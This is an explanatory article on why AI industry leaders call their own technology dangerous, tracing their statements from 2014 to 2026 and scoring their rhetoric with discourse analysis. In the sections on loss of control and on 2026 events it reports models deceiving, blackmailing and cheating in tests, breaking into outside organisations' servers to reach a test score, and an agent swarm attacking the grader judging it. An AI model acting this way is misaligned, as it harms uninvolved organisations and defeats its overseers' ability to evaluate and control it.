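# Why AI Leaders Call Their Own Technology Dangerous

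## Who warns that AI is dangerous, and why does it need explaining?

Since the mid-2010s, the heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have said in public that their technology could cause mass harm, and some have said that it could end human life. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2023, their chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI also signed it.

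Danger statements, in which an AI leader (a founder, chief executive or chief scientist of a company that builds advanced AI) says the technology could do grave harm, are unusual in business. Firms rarely advertise that their product may kill people. The cigarette industry did the opposite. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York where American tobacco executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the scientific findings directly. The comparison is limited because the tobacco executives faced findings about harm their product was already doing, while AI leaders speak mostly of future harm, which is easier to concede.

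Most large companies say nothing publicly about AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledged no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The review sampled the 100 largest companies and a random 100 of the other 900, then weighted the results to represent all 1,000. It checked 539 public documents, including an annual report from every sampled company, against a list of 24 AI risks. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response. A language model did the first coding, and human reviewers checked every classification.

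The thirteen developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged the most risks, naming 8.1 of the 24 on average, compared with 2.9 for the top 100 as a whole. But eleven of the thirteen named discrimination, and only two named misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against the goals of the people who make or use them. None of the top 100 mentioned the concentration of power in those who control AI, or a race that sacrifices safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most serious risks. The review drew its sample from stock-market rankings, so it doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. It provides a baseline for what big companies put in writing, and the speeches of a few AI leaders look even stranger by comparison.

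### The speakers and the dangers they name

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* that both men urged world leaders in September 2026 to cooperate on governing AI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he left the chief executive's post in August 2026 to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later started a competitor, xAI.

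Similar warnings come from independent scientists who have no frontier model to sell. The two most prominent are Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Much of the talk concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People in the field often share their p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has said 10 to 20%. Their estimates are similar to those of the independent scientists Bengio, who has said 20%, and Hinton, who has said 10 to 20%. Altman and Hassabis have said only that the figure is above zero. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said less than 0.01% in 2024. The numbers are hard to compare because speakers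 mean different outcomes and periods. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who formerly worked for the US government, put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

Extinction is also only part of what they fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei compares advanced AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists five dangers that should worry a national security adviser: loss of control, in which AI systems, perhaps with hostile aims of their own, act against human intentions and people cannot stop them; misuse, for example by terrorists; concentrated power, if a dictator or company uses AI to seize control; widespread job loss, even if AI works peacefully;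 and change so fast that it could destabilise society.

Loss of control is the strangest of these to a newcomer. Amodei bases his case for it on how companies make AI systems. He writes that training is closer to "growing" a model than to building one, and that in tests models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and thinks the odds of coming through are good. Events in 2026 gave his argument some support. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails. In an October speech,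 Hassabis called such incidents "early warning shots" and said that worse could follow within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

The kind of danger a leader warns about matters because mass unemployment and extinction sound different to a buyer. A leader who predicts that AI will do half of entry-level office work is also indicating how much employers might pay for it. A warning that AI will escape human control is much harder to read as a sales pitch, though some critics do read it that way.

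### What a leader can gain or lose

It is easy to see how the warnings could help AI companies attract investors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the reasoning in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*: a technology powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk strengthens the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, the month after Amodei's essay, so the warnings did not scare investors away, though this doesn't show that they attracted any. Stock market investors may be less receptive to such warnings. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that Amodei and Altman both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

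Customers divide. A large business may hear that the product is powerful, and a household may hear that it threatens someone's job.

AI leaders also speak to their own staff, who are perhaps their least forgiving audience because many of them share the fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at Anthropic for four months, quit and accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed, agreed publicly that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X alone. A leader who dismissed the danger would have to do so in front of these colleagues, but confirming it gives them a reason to ask why the work continues. Within days of Coxon's warning, Amodei published a plan for slowing the industry down, and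 Altman wrote that development should be slower than it otherwise could be.

A leader who warns regulators about AI may hope for rules that burden rivals more, or for a role in drafting them, but risks rules that bind the leader's own company. Warnings don't automatically produce either result. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruling out a pause that same week because, he said, China would not join one.

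Warnings easily win AI leaders the general public's attention, and also earn them some credit for candour. Amodei has argued that honesty about risk does not harm a company's credibility and may help it. He is not a neutral judge of that, and public opinion of AI is poor. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in early 2026, only 26% viewed AI positively. Warnings can also carry personal risks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders in April 2026 to tone down their rhetoric as they faced personal attacks, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*.

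### Rival accounts of the motive

The simplest explanation is that AI leaders call AI dangerous because they believe it is. The main rival explanation is commercial, that they are boasting about the technology's power to investors and customers. A third is that they want to influence regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that the industry "floods the zone with potential future risks" when it faces awkward evidence and the prospect of rules, and others suspect an attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should govern. Leaders may also warn of danger so that they can present themselves as the people to manage it, which Ng calls playing saviour. This need not involve money, since a leader might simply want to be the one who decides.

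These explanations can overlap, though people often argue as if only one could be right. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said on a call quoted by Axios that the talk was part fundraising, part self-justification, part audience engagement and probably a little ego. Amodei has argued, Axios reports, that a cautious developer should reach the most capable systems first, with firm safeguards, so that reckless rivals do not. Anyone who accepts that argument has a moral reason to raise money and win customers, so sincere concern and commercial interest can go together. Quartz, the business news site, allowed that his January essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade" because an update to Claude came out the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since AI companies release updates so often.

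Motives can also change as people repeat their warnings. Ng describes people who begin with a mild warning, receive attention or praise for it, and become more alarmist, partly because they feel bound to stay consistent with their earlier statements. If he is right, a speaker could come to believe a warning first made for strategic reasons, or learn to exaggerate a real worry. Ng takes a side in this dispute. He openly supports open-source AI and regards extinction scenarios as closer to science fiction than to science, but he concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

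Even if warnings about AI bring in money, that does not show that the leaders who give them are insincere, because a leader who believed the warnings would make as much from them as one who did not. Telling the two apart requires cases where they would behave differently, such as warnings that harm the speaker's own interests, or private remarks made before there was anything to sell.

### Motive and truth

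Whether AI leaders profit from warning about AI has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to superhuman AI stopped, make this point in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that one has to study the technology to find out whether the danger is real. They add that researchers with no corporate stake, themselves included, were warning years before the AI companies existed, and that they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish.

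A leader's motive to warn even when there is no danger makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks a leader would warn with probability 90% if the danger were real and 30% if it were not. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the reader's estimate rises to 25%. If the leader would instead warn with probability 90% either way, because warnings are profitable, the warning carries no information and the estimate stays at 10%. The reader then has to rely on other evidence. The warning would be a reason to lower the estimate only if the leader were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

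The executives' motives still deserve study because outsiders cannot check some of their claims. Frontier AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones months ahead, so, as Axios points out, their leaders often warn about progress that nobody outside can observe. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that neither regulators nor researchers can inspect how large companies in general handle the risks of their AI systems. When outsiders cannot check a claim, they must rely on testimony, and the speaker's reasons for speaking become part of the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that motive tells us "a little" about how far to trust the executives, and for such claims that little matters a lot. Hinton and Bengio are not suspected of commercial motives, but they see less of what happens inside the companies than the executives, who have the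 most at stake. Some claims can be checked later (Hugging Face could examine its own servers), but a forecast about an unreleased model usually cannot be checked in time to act on it.

Motive matters even more when judging the advice that tends to come with a warning. A leader can be right that AI is dangerous and still be self-serving about what to do next. The digital rights group Fight for the Future made this distinction in September 2026, when AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. In the group's *Statement* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, said that the public could not trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them that the technology is dangerous. She wanted Congress to take its advice from independent experts and the communities most affected, and to write rules that neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest companies.

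## What have AI leaders said about the danger since 2014?

### 2014 to 2022: before ChatGPT

In 2014, Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. OpenAI did not exist yet, and he had no AI company to promote. ABC7 New York traces the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Musk's remark appears in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In each of the index's two 2025 editions, the institute collected what the main companies and their leaders had said about such risks.

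Sam Altman's best-known remark dates from 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said AI "will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime there would be great companies. The remark shows that he saw no contradiction between catastrophe and profit, but it sounds half like a joke. A blog post he published that year, on "why machine intelligence is something we should be afraid of", is better evidence of what he thought. He, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

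Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016. Readers can confirm the second date from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a public paper he co-wrote that year. The paper is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and hardly discusses extinction. In 2019, while Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

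### 2023: the extinction statement

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave the warnings a mass audience. In early 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and OpenAI promised in a blog post to proceed as if the risks were existential.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed it. He launched a competitor, xAI, that year and had no model of his own to pause. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, chief executives of companies that would have had to stop such work, did not sign. In May those three signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which asked nothing specific of their companies. The Future of Life Institute's list of the statement's signatories from xAI includes two co-founders but not Musk.

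The statement is only 22 words long. It gives no probability or date and proposes no measures, which helps explain how people who disagree about all three could sign it. The institute lists no signatory from Meta, where LeCun thought the worry was misguided.

Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing and outside audits, and OpenAI proposed an international agency that would concentrate on existential risk. In July 2023 Amodei warned Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years, or by July 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked bad actors from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This loosely fits his forecast, but a blocked attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, and the report came from Amodei's own company.

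### Did the tone change in 2024 and 2025?

A common view is that AI leaders stopped talking about extinction around 2024 and started talking about opportunity and beating China. Altman is the best example. Two years after asking for licensing, he told Congress in May 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from the same year, predicted that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would "feel impressive but manageable". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Even Amodei published a long essay in 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, about how AI could improve the world, and in October 2025 a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership.

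Other statements from the same two years still warned of serious harm. In February 2025, Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and spoke of "threats to the lives of millions of people". In May he warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI, like nuclear energy, could be "terribly destructive", and called the possibility of AI systems deceiving people "incredibly dangerous". Musk said in November 2025 that in the long term AI would be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". That month, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves.

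So Altman's tone changed, while the others' stayed mostly the same. More leaders began to talk about national competition, but Amodei kept warning about the danger as he did so. He came to argue that democracies must build AI first because it is dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows how much the companies differed by the end of 2025. The table combines its two editions.

| Company | What the company says about extreme risks | What its leaders say | Signatories of the 2023 statement |
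| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Warns regularly and unprompted | The same | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah |
| OpenAI | Warns sometimes | Altman warned less by 2025 | Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely mentions them | DeepMind's leaders warn regularly in interviews, Google's do not | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim |
| xAI | Nothing | Musk has warned since 2014 | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu |
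| Meta | Rarely mentions them | Mark Zuckerberg and LeCun argued against the worry | None listed |
| Z.ai (China) | Rarely mentions them | Chief executive and chief scientist have acknowledged them | None listed |
| DeepSeek (China) | Nothing until late 2025 | Chief executive rarely speaks in public | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Rarely mentions them | The same | None listed |

The comparison is limited partly because the Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and so has a side in the argument. It also selected quotations without counting how often each leader said what, so a leader who warned once a month in 2023 and once a year in 2025 could look unchanged. The institute's two editions also describe Altman's tone over the same period differently, as "notably more optimistic" in the summer of 2025 and "slightly more optimistic" by the end of the year.

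Beijing instructed DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so its chief executive's silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. When Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, spoke at a state-backed conference in November 2025, he was pessimistic. He expected AI to free people from work entirely and thought this would shake society "to its core".

### January to August 2026: from warnings to speed

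Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, dealt with AI that, according to Axios's summary, he expected within a year or two. By the summer, the leaders were arguing more about how fast the companies should develop AI than about whether the danger existed.

Anthropic started that argument with *When AI builds itself*, a long post that Scientific American dates to 4 June. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. They wrote that AI had not reached that point and might never reach it, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. According to SiliconANGLE, Clark thought some models might be able to do it within two years.

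Clark and Favaro supported this with figures from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although they conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since it measures quantity. The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude was still much worse than people at deciding which problems were worth working on. Outsiders could not check most of these numbers, but the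 concessions make them more believable.

Anthropic then argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, and promised to research how that might work. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification is hard because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause along with the others if such a system existed, but it saw little use in stopping alone, which would mostly change who was ahead.

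OpenAI had published a different view the day before. It wanted democratic governments to set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quotes OpenAI's position that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

Critics were harsher. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that Anthropic wanted the government "to save us from... you". According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, thought the company was preparing for its stock market listing and wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take". Marcus's charge gained some support in November, when Amodei wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".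 That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to join a verified pause. The two statements are consistent if "infeasible" means that nobody will ever build the verification system, but then Anthropic would never have to act on its June offer.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models during testing, which gave AI leaders actual events to cite. Meta reported a similar case in early August. OpenAI said its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information to cheat with, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Some researchers objected to calling this behaviour "rogue", because people had set the goal. Earlier statements about loss of control had relied on forecasts and on experiments inside the labs,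 but these models had attacked outside organisations that had no part in the tests.

Several leaders published plans in July. On the 14th, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test the most capable models before release. On the 27th, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips China needs. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares these plans with those of leaders who drew the opposite conclusion.

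On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" became the companies' word that year for deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. The signatories, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

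Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, so the petition was not a revolt. He also said he had discussed with the White House the need for pacing, which he thought was "in everyone's interest". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the signatories accepted that no lab could realistically slow down by itself. OpenAI's own statement on the petition, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

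### September 2026: "We Must Pace the Frontier"

About six weeks later, on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems follow the intentions of the people responsible for them.) Axios reported that Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week.

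Amodei (2026) then called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies had to make their models more capable at a slower rate. He said two things had changed his mind over the preceding months. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which, by his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He did not blame OpenAI alone, because Anthropic and others had had similar but milder incidents.

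The July swarm did little damage because its abilities were limited, but abilities were growing quickly. Amodei therefore wrote that if the next swarm is equally misaligned but more capable, then within 6 to 12 months it could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a worry and gave no probability. It is still one of the more specific danger statements any AI leader has made, because he gave a mechanism and a period, March to September 2027. It is also hard to refute, because if no such swarm appears, Amodei can say that the safeguards worked.

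He asked for three things:

1. Each frontier AI company should give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that may be illegal under competition law, so he wanted government help.
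3. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Amodei also wanted a narrow competition-law waiver that would let rivals talk about safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks.

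Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. He wrote that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so he thought that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He promised that under coordinated pacing, frontier developers would keep their "commercial advantage" and the United States would keep its lead. The argument is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if it did not also suit Anthropic, since a slowdown on those terms protects the companies that are ahead.

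Altman answered the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in an X post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators with employee-like access too. Bloomberg had reported the day before that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk replied "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons.

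In a longer post that weekend, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of powerful systems, or a few people or companies could hold too much of the power. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* lists safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards among Altman's remedies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to keep public confidence in American companies. He also wanted companies to begin coordinating without waiting for legislation. In June, OpenAI had insisted that governments should decide the pace, and in July Altman had still wanted governments to control the tools and make the decisions.

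The White House adopted a milder version of the idea. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at a meeting with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

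By November the two companies had begun the first step, to different degrees. Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Amodei, meanwhile, proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing more generally.

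### The leaders who reject the warnings

Some of the most powerful people in the industry think this talk is wrong or harmful, but they disagree about why.

LeCun denied that the technology was anywhere near dangerous. In October 2024 he called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." and said it was too early to worry about superintelligence when nobody had even a rough idea of how to build a machine "smarter than a house cat". As a description of what AI can do, the comparison now looks wrong. He was partly making a point about design, since he thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. But a model can break into a company's computer systems without that understanding, so an AI system need not match a cat in every respect before it can do harm. LeCun worked for Meta when he said this and has since left to start a company that pursues a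 rival approach to AI, which gives him a professional stake in the claim that language models are a dead end.

Marc Andreessen is an investor and does not run an AI company, but his views are influential in Silicon Valley. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is a machine without wants of its own and so has no reason to kill anyone. The July 2026 incidents are a good argument against this, because OpenAI's models did not need to hate Hugging Face to break into its servers. They did so because it helped them pursue a test score. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI start-ups, which would have to pay to comply with any strict safety rules.

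Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg of Meta accept that AI will be very powerful and fear that too few people will control it. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that he lay awake worrying about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile government or a company. He dismissed deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" but thought the concern about biological weapons made sense. In July 2026 he argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would keep a handful of companies and governments from controlling the world. A week or so later Meta disclosed that one of its own models had found a way around another company's digital security, which made loss of control seem less theoretical.

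Huang argued that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give American developers and security teams more tools against attackers. On 24 July he rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models. His argument has force because defenders who cannot afford the best closed models still need something to work with. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Huang's commercial interest is at least as plain as Amodei's. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so it gains when more companies build models and loses if governments restrict chip exports to China, as Amodei wants.

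Huang and Amodei both ask for policies that would help their own companies, so it would be unfair to hold that against only one of them. When the White House asked for signatures in September, Huang's and Zuckerberg's companies signed the same accord as Anthropic. Zuckerberg spoke there of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned".

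### Harm, date and remedy

In 2026, the worst harm AI leaders warn about is still much the same "existential threat" that Musk described in 2014. They have since added nearer and smaller harms: biological weapons in 2023, mass unemployment in 2025 and a captured internet in 2026. Outsiders can check these warnings more easily, so a leader who gives them is more likely to be caught if they are wrong. Altman and Zuckerberg both worry about concentrated power, which suggests that those who warn about AI and those who doubt the warnings agree more than their slogans suggest.

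The warnings in 2014, 2015 and the 2023 statement gave no date, while the time given in September 2026 was 6 to 12 months. For Amodei, who gives the most dates, much of this apparent shortening is just time passing. In 2023 he expected help with biological weapons by 2025 or 2026. In early 2025 he said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and in January 2026 he still expected it in a year or two. His September forecast ends in 2027. These forecasts concern different events, so they aren't one prediction repeated. But he has not moved the date back each time it came near, which is what failed prophets usually do.

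The remedies leaders proposed changed the most, and not in one direction. Leaders asked for oversight in 2014 and for licences and an international agency in 2023. By 2025 Altman was arguing against government approval. In 2026 he and Amodei both asked for a slowdown, which neither had supported when the Future of Life Institute proposed one in 2023. Neither offered to slow down alone. Of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, Anthropic took on only one without waiting for anyone else. It accepted embedded evaluators, who check and report on the company's work but have no power to slow it.

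## How do researchers analyse the language of these warnings?

Researchers can use critical discourse analysis to study how people word their claims and relate those choices to the speakers' power and interests. Two AI leaders can describe the same danger and leave readers with different ideas of who is responsible. "AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs" makes the technology the actor, while "Employers will buy our product and dismiss half their junior staff" identifies a customer and a seller.

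Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, applied the method to 14 texts that AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina follows the linguist Norman Fairclough, who divided the work into describing a text, interpreting it and explaining it by its social setting. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, which promises "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree", shows how this works:

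- **Describing** means looking at vocabulary and grammar. In Altman's sentence AI has the abilities, and "we" merely benefit from them.
- **Interpreting** means asking what the author is trying to do, for which readers and in reply to whom. Pérez-Urbina thinks Altman wanted to counter gloomy predictions, and that words like "shared" and "everyone" answer in advance the objection that AI will make society less equal.
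- **Explaining** means asking why people in that position write that way at that time. Altman presents AI as the result of thousands of years of progress. This helps to justify enormous spending, and he wrote it in a year when investors put more than $100 billion into AI companies.

Anyone can check the grammar against the text, but Altman's reasons for his wording are much harder to check. Fairclough's method has no test for whether he chose his words to justify the spending or simply believes in progress.

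### How Pérez-Urbina scored the texts

Pérez-Urbina looked for the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", a name coined for the study. It means an excessive, often uncritical trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. Each of the doctrine's four components has three codes that an analyst can attach to a sentence, and codes for the central beliefs count double.

| Component | Counts once | Counts double |
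| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech goggles | Framing a social problem as a technical one; assuming that a technical answer settles it; putting efficiency first | None |
| Solutionism | Preferring a narrow fix; urging rapid adoption without much scrutiny | Assuming the problem has a single definition |
| Techno-chauvinism | Treating technology as objective and superior | Treating technology as always the answer; treating it as the engine of progress |
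| Cult of technology | None | Promising a near-utopian future; crediting technology with almost magical power; undervaluing other solutions |

A sentence that explicitly contradicts one of these beliefs gets an opposite code of the same weight.

Ten more codes cover how authors respond to worries about AI. Proposing a technical solution, dismissing a worry or playing it down counts double in favour of the doctrine. Reporting someone else's criticism, justifying a risk, refuting it, deflecting it or presenting it as harmless counts once in favour. Only two responses count against the doctrine. Acknowledging a risk in one's own voice counts once, and proposing a remedy that is not mainly technical counts double.

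To compare texts of different lengths, Pérez-Urbina converts each count to a rate per 1,000 words and multiplies it by its weight. Adding up the results gives a total in favour of the doctrine, *P*, and a total against it, *A*. The two metrics are then:

- adherence = *P* − *A*
- balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

Positive adherence means the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

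Suppose an invented essay of 2,000 words contains these sentences:

| What the sentences do | Number | Per 1,000 words | Weight | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise a near-utopian future | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 in favour |
| Put efficiency first | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 in favour |
| Propose a technical fix for a danger | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 in favour |
| Acknowledge a danger | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 against |

*P* is 9 and *A* is 3, so adherence is 6 and balance is 3/12, or 0.25. The essay leans strongly towards the doctrine even though its author acknowledges danger more often than anything else. If the author proposed four laws instead of the four technical fixes, *P* would fall to 5 and *A* would rise to 7, so adherence would be −2 and balance 5/12, or about 0.42. The warnings are the same in both versions, so the essay changes sides only because of its remedies.

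### What the scores showed

On average, the executives' and investors' texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but their scores varied widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were almost as one-sided in the other direction. Ten of the 14 authors' texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the driver of progress.

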